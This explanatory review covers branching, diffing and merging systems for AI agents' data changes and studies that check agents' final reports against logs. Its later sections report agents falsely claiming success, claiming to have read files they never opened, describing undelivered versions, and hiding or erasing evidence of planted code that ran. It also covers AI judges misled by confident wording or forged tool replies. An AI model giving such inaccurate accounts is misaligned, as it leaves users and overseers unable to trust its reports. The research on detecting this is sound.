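| Diff after changing 1 million rows | 3.3 seconds | 432 seconds |
| Merge 1,000 changed rows | 0.35 seconds | 322 seconds |
| Merge 1 million changed rows | 16 seconds | 471 seconds |

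The diff for a million changed rows took 3.3 seconds when the table had a primary key, a field that identifies each row, and 60 seconds when it didn't.

To merge a branch, Git4Data compares each changed row with its version from before the split. If only one side changed the row, Git4Data keeps that change. If both sides changed it in different ways, Git4Data stops the merge, keeps the live row, or takes the branch's row, depending on the policy the user chose. Because it compares whole rows, it finds a conflict even if the agent corrected a customer's address and a colleague corrected the same customer's phone number. Git4Data also can't yet compare branches whose tables have incompatible structures, and its developers haven't yet tried it on production work.

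### Chronos: one branch across several stores

Many tasks write to more than one kind of storage. An agent that investigates a fault might save a report as a file, record it in a database and add it to a search index. If it merges these changes one at a time, a colleague may find the report in the index before the file exists.

*CHRONOS* (Zhou, Mohoney and colleagues, 2026) describes Chronos, a system that puts files, relational databases and a search database on a single branch. Chronos sits between the agent and the existing programs, which need no changes.

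Chronos gives each branch a range of whole numbers and labels each version of a record with the range in which it is visible. Suppose the main branch has the numbers 0 to 99 and contains a meeting at 2 pm, visible throughout that range. An agent's new branch receives 2 to 49, and the main branch now reads at 50. Both can see the meeting, so Chronos doesn't copy it. If the agent moves the meeting to 3 pm, Chronos stores:

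| Visible from | Time of meeting |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 2 pm |
| 2 to 49 | 3 pm |
| 50 to 99 | 2 pm |

The agent sees the new time, and everyone on the main branch sees the old one. A query needs only one extra condition, however many branches exist. In the researchers' tests, throughput in PostgreSQL fell by a factor of 1.18 to 1.75. Queries in the analytics database DuckDB took 1.12 times as long on average, and searches in the search database Qdrant took 1.34 times as long.

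To merge, Chronos first writes the changes to every store without making them visible. It then makes them all visible with one update to a central record. If the target branch has changed since the comparison, Chronos repeats the comparison before merging.

Zhou and colleagues tested this with 32 agents that investigated separate incidents and published their reports to a shared branch. Chronos finished in 378 seconds and never exposed a partly merged report. When the agents merged into each store independently, only 10 of the 32 finished without a mismatch between stores. Making the agents take turns prevented mismatches but took 6,876 seconds.

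Speed matters because agents may create far more branches than people do. In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five existing database systems on BranchBench, a set of five such workloads, and none completed all five. Neon, a branching database, completed only 3% of a 1,000-step search before reaching its branch limit. Chronos completed all five workloads. A computing group at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, already uses it.

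### Ordinary documents under Git

Some office work can go straight into Git because it consists of text. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) describes six weeks in which three agent tools edited one person's job applications, language-study notes and administrative deadlines. All of this was kept in plain text files in a single repository, so every committed edit had a readable diff.

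The account lists 118 failures by agents. The largest group, with 48, was stale text, meaning statements that became false because something else changed. For example, an agent added an instruction file but didn't update the number of such files given in another document. The diff shows the new file, but it can't show the outdated number, because nobody edited it.

A program that checked the count before each commit solved this problem. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi repeated the task without the program, the agent left a wrong count in all three runs. With the program, the agent corrected the count in both runs it completed. Such a program works only for facts that software can look up. For other statements, the author asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to search the whole repository, and each search found about half of 47 known stale statements.

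These figures come from one user, who found 35 of the 48 cases in one day of audits. But the cause is common in office documents. For example, if Ana's agent changes a delivery date in a contract, the old date may remain in a cover letter, a budget and a reminder.

Keeping documents in Git also didn't ensure that each commit was a meaningful unit of work. Automatic synchronisation between a laptop and a server produced 336 of the repository's first 929 commits. The written account of a change could also cause harm. One agent removed a personal identifier from a file, then repeated the identifier in its log entry about the removal.

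### Messages and payments

Ana can undo a bad database change by discarding the branch that contains it, but discarding the branch won't unsend an email the agent has already sent to Tom. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) calls an effect irreversible if the software that runs the agent can't restore the earlier state by itself, and gives emails and public posts as examples.

Restoring an earlier snapshot can even lead an agent to repeat an action it has already taken. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, receives approval for the purchase and authorises payment to a supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to compare another supplier. The restored workspace has no record of the payment, so the agent might order a second laptop. The researchers'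 remedy is a separate record of calls that the agent can't edit and that remains after a restore.

The simplest protection is a draft, which lets a person read a message before it goes out. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that does something similar automatically. Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then writes a confirmation email. Atomix makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them, perhaps for a fee, but it holds the email until the whole task is ready. If the flight booking fails, it cancels the others and discards the email. In a test with 500 valid and 500 invalid emails, it sent all the valid ones and none of the invalid ones. This protection depends on someone correctly labelling each tool as reversible or irreversible.

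Holding a message doesn't work when the agent needs the reply to continue. For example, an agent may have to ask a supplier for a delivery date before it can book a courier. The practical solution is to split the task there, so that Ana approves the question first and approves the booking after seeing the supplier's answer.

Approval also doesn't guarantee that the later steps succeed together. *Beyond Memory* (2026) points out that no local procedure can guarantee that an irreversible action and a change in an unrelated remote system either both happen or neither does. It recommends storing intended actions in a list called an outbox and, where possible, delivering them so that sending one twice has no further effect. *Cordon* (2026) notes that once an action has left the system, the only options are to record it and try to compensate for it, for example with a refund.

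### Other people's changes

A comparison of two snapshots shows what changed but not who changed it. If Ana moves the team lunch while the agent is booking the review, the diff of her calendar will contain both changes. The agent could get the blame for her edit, or she could approve the agent's mistake, thinking a colleague had made the change.

Agent-Diff avoids this problem because each agent has its own database. On live data, software can isolate an agent's changes by comparing the agent's branch with its starting point. This works only if everyone's changes go through the branching system, so Chronos can't protect a table that someone edits directly.

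An agent may also act on information that has since changed. Atomix tracks what each task read and cancels a waiting task if someone has updated one of those records. The agent then has to try again with current data.

Merging rows correctly doesn't ensure that the combined result makes sense. Suppose two agents on separate branches each book the same meeting room for 2 pm. They add different rows to the calendar, so the merge finds no conflict and the room is double-booked. Gou and colleagues list this kind of problem as unsolved, and Chronos can't enforce a database's own rules about which combinations of records are allowed. The best available remedy is to check the merged result before anyone can see it. Atomix lets users add their own check before a task becomes final.

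### Services that show only part of their state

Google Calendar may send cancellation emails when someone deletes a meeting with guests. Agent-Diff's replicas leave out notifications because they don't affect the benchmark's tasks, but Ana would want to know that forty customers had received a cancellation email. Neither she nor her agent can take a complete snapshot of Google's systems. Ang and colleagues conclude that outside services would have to provide versioned interfaces, or others would have to approximate them by replaying or modelling their behaviour.

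An organisation can see more if it runs the database itself. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, describe EffectMatch, which compares the changes an operation makes with those that an application approved. In their example, an agent has approval to mark invoice 4711 as paid. The update succeeds, but it also sets off a trigger, a rule inside the database that adds a notification nobody approved. If A is the set of approved changes and E the set of actual ones, then:

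A = {invoice 4711: pending → paid}

E = {invoice 4711: pending → paid; new notification}

EffectMatch makes the comparison before the changes become permanent. Since E differs from A, it reverses both changes and stops any work that depends on them. If it can't establish that E is complete, it classifies the result as indeterminate. This can happen when an outside payment service receives a request but its reply gets lost. Retrying might pay the invoice twice, so EffectMatch halts until someone finds out what happened.

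In tests on 206 business tasks, EffectMatch allowed every correct operation and blocked every incorrect one. However, some of its settings compare only the type of change, the table and the number of changes. Under those settings, an agent that should have marked invoice 4711 as paid but marked invoice 4712 would pass. Zhang and colleagues offer a stricter comparison that includes the individual record and its values.

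For services that don't allow such control, the best substitute is a record of the agent's calls and the service's replies. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* used one to look for unrequested changes in tasks that only involved looking up information. An agent that worked through a command line made such changes in 9 of 465 tasks, and one that used predefined tools did so in 2 of 466. Such a record would miss a notification that a trigger created if the service's reply didn't include it.

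### Exact diffs that people can't read

Calendar software might store Ana's appointments as numbers and codes. The diff for her booking could then look like this:

```
- events | 203 | u_17 | 1780581600 | 1780585200 | 2 | null
+ events | 310 | u_17 | 1780581600 | 1780585200 | 1 | r_4
```

It is exact, but Ana would probably not notice that she was about to miss the dentist. She needs a preview in the terms that her calendar uses:

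```
Deleted:  Dentist, Thursday 4 June, 2-3 pm
Created:  Upload review, Thursday 4 June, 2-3 pm, Room 4
```

Software should generate the preview from the diff. If the agent writes the preview, Ana is relying on a message again, and the agent may leave out the deletion.

Chronos does a similar translation for files. It stores them as blocks in a database, but converts changed blocks back into file names and positions and shows conflicting text as an ordinary line-by-line diff. The evaluations of Git4Data and Chronos measured how fast the systems compute and merge changes, not whether people notice a bad change. That would be worth testing, since even experienced reviewers miss faults in code diffs.

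Large changes need a summary as well. If an agent changes 10,000 prices, nobody will read 10,000 pairs of rows. A program could group the changes by size and put the exceptions first, such as "3 prices set to zero, 9,997 prices raised by 5%". Ana could then open the three suspicious rows. The grouping might still hide an error, for example if 200 products should have kept their old prices.

### Actions that leave no difference

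Suppose an agent creates a calendar event with the wrong date, invites forty customers, notices the mistake and deletes the event. The calendar is the same before and after, so the diff is empty, although the customers have received an invitation and a cancellation. Git4Data's diff also omits intermediate changes, because it combines all the changes to a row into one.

A count of writes can reveal some of this activity. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) uses counters in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing agents. The counters increase whenever an agent adds, updates or removes a row, so a repeated write counts twice even if it leaves the same final value. The check compares only these counts, so it doesn't show whether the values were right. EffectMatch can record each write instead of the net difference, but this gives someone a longer list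 to check.

Reading data doesn't change it either, so an agent can copy a customer list into a message to the wrong person and leave the customer table unchanged. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* was meant to count leaks of protected rows, but its scoring program never included that measure. To find such a leak, Ana would need the text of every message the agent sent and a record of its calls that includes queries as well as changes.

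## Tests of agents' reports against records of what they did

When an agent finishes a task, it usually writes a closing report to its user, such as "I've successfully booked the upload review for Thursday at 2 pm." Like a commit message, the report is in the writer's own words and may be incomplete or false. To find out how often this happens, researchers have compared thousands of closing reports with databases, session transcripts and logs that software kept while the agents worked.

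### Success claimed after a failed task

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the system's state shows that it did not. Most of the runs come from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. A language model plays the customer, the agent looks up and changes records with tools, and software compares the final state with the correct one. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs:

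| Domain | Runs | Failed | Failures that claimed success | The same, as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | 6% |

A program sorted the failed runs by searching each agent's last message for set phrases. It counted "successfully" or "all set" as a claim of success, and counted "unable to process" or a transfer to a human as an honest failure. It found 616 false successes and 753 honest failures. The other 361 messages contained both kinds of phrase or neither. A person read 200 runs from the first two groups and agreed with the program's label in 91.5% of them.

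The sorting counts a confident message with a wrong final state as a false success, without checking whether the message is false. For example, if an agent deleted Ana's dentist appointment and reported only that it had booked her upload review, its report would count as a false success even though it was true. Some of the 616 reports may be incomplete in this way.

Advani also used runs from AppWorld, the set of simulated apps, where the agent ends a task by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Two of the four agent designs always wrote "success" if they wrote anything, so Advani left them out. The other two wrote a status in 1,879 failed runs, and it was "success" in 1,425 of them (75.8%). These runs used the older models GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder.

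### From failures to claims

The 36% and 75.8% are shares of failures. If Ana reads that a task succeeded, she wants to know how likely that claim is to be false, which also depends on how often the agent fails. If f is the share of runs that fail, c is the share of failures that the agent reports as successes, and the agent reports all its real successes, then:

share of success claims that are false = f·c / (f·c + 1 − f)

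In tau2-bench, agents failed 17.5% of runs and reported 35.6% of those failures as successes, so about 7% of their success claims were false. In AppWorld, the two agent designs wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those claims (71%) were false. The AppWorld rate is ten times as high mainly because its older agents failed about three quarters of the runs in which they gave a status. If an agent failed only 2% of its tasks and reported half of those failures as successes, about 1% of its success claims would be false.

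The share of failures is still useful for comparing how models report bad results. In tau2-bench, it ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani found that the Qwen model often reasoned that an action must have worked, without checking whether it had.

### AI judges of finished runs

A company that runs thousands of agent tasks might have another model read each transcript and judge whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five such judges with several prompts and scored them by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

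The highest score by any judge was 0.64, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't see the agent's closing message. The same model scored 0.63 when it had the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken.

Advani argues that the judges took confident language as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated confident runs 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than runs that admitted failure. But this can't be the whole explanation, because hiding the closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score only from 0.58 to 0.64, and GPT-4o's from 0.49 to 0.52.

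The judges also did badly on AppWorld, with a best score of 0.54, but that test is hard to interpret because all 200 runs had failed. A perfect judge would have called every run a failure with equal confidence and scored 0.5.

A simple classifier trained on word frequencies had an AUROC of 0.83 on customer-service tasks it hadn't seen. Advani reports that it finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge for the same amount of human review. This comparison is unfair to the judge because false successes were much more common in its test runs, at about 45% compared with about 7% for the classifier, as implied by the published precision and recall. Flagging a tenth of the judge's runs could find at most about 22% of the false successes, and the judge found 13%. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, so the classifier probably is better, though its AUROC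 fell to about 0.69 when it was moved between the airline and shop tasks.

Newer models can do much better on a different task. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra check individual claims in coding agents' reports against the session transcripts. When they asked it only to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them, and 79% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When they also gave it a list of common kinds of error, those figures rose to 87% and 91%. They scored it only on claims that the transcript could settle, about a fifth of which were false or unsupported. Where such claims are rarer, a larger share of its flags would be wrong.

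### Work that leaves no diff

Suppose Ana asks an agent to read 200 supplier contracts, find every clause that allows a price increase, and write a one-page summary. The state diff will contain one new page whether the agent opened all 200 contracts or only 12. A state diff also doesn't show whether an agent searched, compared, checked a calculation or decided that nothing needed to change. If the agent writes "I read all 200 contracts", a reader can check that claim only against a record of what the agent opened.

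Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested reports of this kind in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. Their benchmark, OverclaimBench, measures overclaiming, which is reporting work that the agent's own transcript shows it did not do. Its five tasks each involve reviewing 100 to 519 files: a security audit, a check of server settings, a decision on whether to release software, a review of mathematical proofs, and a plan for a software team's next few weeks. The files for each task fit within the context window of every commercial model, so agents did not need to skip any for lack of space. The prompts also asked each agent to describe the scope of its review.

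The researchers used a lenient test of reading. They identified the lines that occurred in only one file and counted a file as opened if at least one of its unique lines appeared in the output of a tool. They included files that the agent's helpers (subagents) had read. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each incomplete review with the agent's report and put it in one of three groups:

| Agent and task | What it reported | Files opened | Group |
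|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, proofs | That it had read all 240 proof files in full | 1 of 240 | False claim |
| GPT-5.6-terra, release check | That it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" | 136 of 221 | Silent about the gap |
| Claude Opus 5, proofs | That it had read 74 proofs line by line, and that the main gap was 113 unread ones | 87 of 240 | Admitted |

Twelve models made 1,140 runs, and 774 (67.9%) left at least one file unopened. Of the reports on these incomplete runs, 409 falsely claimed a full review, 213 did not mention the gap and 152 acknowledged it. Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. These two groups make up 80.4% of incomplete runs, or 54.6% of all runs.

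These rates come from unusually demanding tasks. The researchers made the collections large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. A competent reviewer might also write a good one-page brief on a system's main risks without opening every file, so an incomplete review is excusable, but giving a false account of the review is not.

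The test probably missed some overclaiming. One GPT-5.6-sol run opened all 240 proof files and reported that it had read all of them, but it saw only 57% of their lines. The test counted this run as complete. Among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% saw less than half of the lines.

A transcript shows that an agent received a text, but not that the agent examined it. In a separate check, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step. In some of its reports, the model restated the step in its correct form, approved the proof, and claimed to have checked it line by line. The only way to test that claim is to look for errors that a line-by-line check should have found.

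The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had fully read and 1.8% of the others. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a full review, it missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% in runs where it opened every file. The agents that made false claims missed more because they had read less, but their claims gave users no reason to look again. In runs where the agent admitted leaving files unread, it missed even more, 77%, but the user knew the review was incomplete.

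In 1,200 further runs by six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in half and forbade them in the other half. Requiring them reduced incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, so the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183. The misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 81% to 94%, which would look like a decline in honesty without the counts. A user who delegates the reading would receive fewer misleading reports, though each remaining gap would be more likely to go unmentioned.

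### Whether silence counts as a false report

The headline figure of 80.4% depends on counting silence together with false claims. The choice makes a large difference to individual models:

| Model | Incomplete runs | False claim | Silent | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 56% | 40% | 4% |

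Grok-4.6 has the lowest rate of false claims among the twelve models. When silence also counts, its rate rises to 76%, and Claude Opus 5 has the lowest rate, at 59%.

In this benchmark there is a good case for adding silent and false reports together, because the prompt asked about the scope of the review. An agent that lists what it covered and leaves out 85 unopened files has given a misleading answer. GPT-5.6-terra's statement about compiling 221 modules is true, but most readers would take it to mean that the agent had read them. The two groups are also the hardest to tell apart. The AI judge assessed each incomplete run eight times and gave the same verdict all eight times in 705 of 774 cases. Most of its disagreements were about whether a report was silent or false.

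Outside the benchmark, an omission is often harmless. If Ana asks which contracts expire this year, and the agent finds the dates in an index, she may not need to know that it never opened the contracts. But if the agent said it had read them, its report would be false. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) finds that a direct question about the state of a task often recovers a report that the agent had omitted, but doesn't correct one that was wrong. Researchers should therefore publish separate counts of omissions and false reports, and combine them only where the user asked for the missing information or clearly needed it.

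### Reports contradicted by the agent's own records

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build, extend or improve other agents. For two of these kinds of task, they compared each coding agent's final report with its session transcript, the files it delivered and the feedback it had received. They called a report unsupported only if these records contradicted it, so a report did not count as false just because an agent that had passed its practice cases later failed on hidden ones.

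By this strict rule, 6 of 42 reports on new agents and 3 of 19 on improved agents were unsupported. All nine were among the 40 reports that claimed completion. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial or complete failure. This fits the kernel developers' assumption that an admission is easier to believe than a claim of success, but 21 reports is a small sample, and an admission can be exaggerated, as the one from Replit's agent was.

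Several of the false reports described real work on a version other than the one delivered. A GPT-5.5 agent listed improvements from its fourth attempt but delivered its third, which lacked them. A diff of the delivered files would have exposed this. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both practice cases, but it had run only earlier versions, all of which differed from the file it delivered. Yang and colleagues describe a similar error, in which an agent called a new fix "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of an older commit.

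To catch errors like these, a reader has to know which version each test examined. Git's IDs can help. If Ana's test software stores the ID of the tree it tested, Tom can compare it with the ID of the tree in her commit. If the two differ, somebody edited the files after the test.

The agents that the coding agents delivered also made false claims. In 13 of the 33 extended products that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent reported at least one outcome that the product's state or effect log contradicted. An effect log is a record, kept by the software around the agent, of the actions that took effect. One agent reported that it had applied a change to a workspace exactly once, but the log recorded no such change and the file was still missing.

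Events can be missing from an agent's final files as well as from its final report. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, planted a file in agents' workspaces that ran unwanted code and left a marker behind. The code ran in 62 of 90 trials, and 49 of those ended with no mention of the problem in a final report. Three other reports denied that the code had run. In ten trials the agent deleted or overwrote the marker, so someone who inspected only the final files would have missed it or found something else in its place. A monitor outside the agent's environment kept the whole history.

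### What each record can confirm

No single record is enough for every sentence an agent might write. For Ana's agents, the main differences are:

| Claim in the report | State, or state diff | Session transcript | Effect log |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The review is at 2 pm" | Confirms it | Shows the request and the service's reply | Shows the change, but not whether someone later undid it |
| "I changed nothing else" | Confirms the net result within the part compared | Misses side effects that no reply mentioned | Confirms it for the actions it covers, including ones the agent reversed |
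| "I read all 200 contracts" | No evidence | Can disprove it, and can confirm that the text arrived | Evidence only if it also covers reads |
| "I sent one invitation" | Evidence only if the system keeps sent messages | Shows the calls, but perhaps not automatic retries | Confirms it if it covers deliveries |
| "I chose 2 pm because Tom is busy earlier" | Shows whether Tom is busy | Shows whether the agent looked at Tom's calendar | No evidence of the reason |

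A transcript is especially easy to overrate because it records tools' replies to the agent, which may not match what happened. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent that submitted a product return and received a forged reply saying that it had worked. The agent declared the task finished without checking the order. A judge that relied on the reply would also have concluded that the task was finished.

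Accurate tool output can still mislead if it is poorly worded. In *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026), AI checkers evaluated false answers that were based on tool output that obscured its limits, such as how much of the data it covered. In three groups of cases, the checkers accepted all 90 false answers when the wording was misleading and none when it was clear.

Looking at the state has a different difficulty, which is timing. Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026), in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, asked agents to copy a file to another storage site, or to delete one from every site, within 30 seconds. Changes in this system take time to spread. A separate program looked at the state every three seconds until the deadline, and the researchers used its verdicts to assess simpler ways of deciding whether a task was done:

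| Basis for the decision | Failed copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| Accepted calls and a healthy service | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| An AI judge that read the transcript | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One look at the state when the agent reported | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The judge avoided false acceptances by accepting very few runs. It accepted no deletion runs, including the 40 that succeeded. Checking the state once worked well for copies but badly for deletions.

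Before 20 of the 21 false reports about copies, the agent had read something back from the system. In six cases it saw that nothing had arrived and reported success anyway. In others it assumed the file had arrived because the system had accepted the transfer job, or mistook the size of a whole folder for the size of the file. Telling an agent to check its work therefore doesn't guarantee that it will interpret the result correctly.

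### Whether independent checking reduces false reports

The low rate of false success in tau2-bench's telecom tasks suggests that agents make fewer false claims of success when someone else can check the result. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also operate the phone, see whether it works, and may correct an agent that wrongly declares the problem solved.

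This result doesn't establish the cause, which Advani treats only as a hypothesis. Only one domain is of this kind, and it had just 15 false successes. Its tasks also differ in other ways, since repairing a phone connection is unlike issuing a refund, and agents failed only 11% of telecom runs, against 22% in each of the other domains. The list of phrases may have missed some telecom claims, such as "your internet should work now", but that can't explain the whole gap. Even if every unclear telecom message were a false success, the share would be 21%, less than half the rate in the other domains. A proper test would run the same telecom tasks in two versions and let the customer see the phone's state in only one.

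Controlled experiments provide better evidence. In *Callability Is Not Operability*, Wang (2026) kept the task, model, starting state and injected fault the same and varied only the agent's tools. Adding a way to verify the final state cut incorrect final claims by an average of 27.8 percentage points across three models. The benefit varied a good deal by model. It also depends on the faults Wang injected, so the average doesn't predict the benefit in ordinary work.

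Orzechowski and colleagues went further and had a program, rather the agent, decide when to report a task complete. The program withheld each report of completion until it had observed the required state. If the state was wrong, it waited or sent the agent back to try again. It accepted 109 of 112 copying runs, and later observations contradicted none of them. The other three ended with an explicit statement that the result was unverified. The procedure raised spending on the model by 5% to 17% for the two models whose costs the researchers measured.

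The agents' reports may be no more reliable under such a system. In a related test, the researchers told agents the exact condition and deadline in advance. Failures fell from 23 to 8 in 56 runs, but the agents still reported six of the eight as complete. False reports fell mostly because the agents failed less often.

Weaker checks on agents' reports help less. *Coati* (2026) describes an agent that operates phone apps and an audit that checks its claims to have finished a task. Over three trials, the audit rejected 61 claims, after which the agent solved 40 of the tasks and reported failure on the other 21. Of the claims the audit accepted, 16 of 299 (5%) were false, compared with 9 of 112 (8%) without the audit, a difference that could be due to chance.

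In one of Coati's tasks, the agent had to hide every listing marked "Sold". It hid one of six and claimed to have finished. An earlier audit, which checked only the final screen, accepted the claim because the other five listings were further down the page. In another run, the agent did a similar task correctly, but the audit rejected the result three times because no single screen showed all six items.

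A fresh check can catch false reports even without new evidence. In *RUIBench* (2026), coding agents controlled robots, and 82.1% of Claude Code's failed runs and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim of completion. A fresh model, given only the final images the agent had already received, recognised 70% of Claude Code's false claims and 81% of Codex's. Telling the agent about failed actions as it worked had a much smaller effect, because a robot can carry out every movement successfully and still leave the object in the wrong place.

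A check can confirm only the condition someone wrote for it. Orzechowski and colleagues' program compares the size of the copied file with the expected size, so it would accept a corrupted file of the right size. For Ana's 200 contracts, a program could accept the summary only if the text of every contract had reached the agent, but it would still accept a summary that overlooked a price increase.
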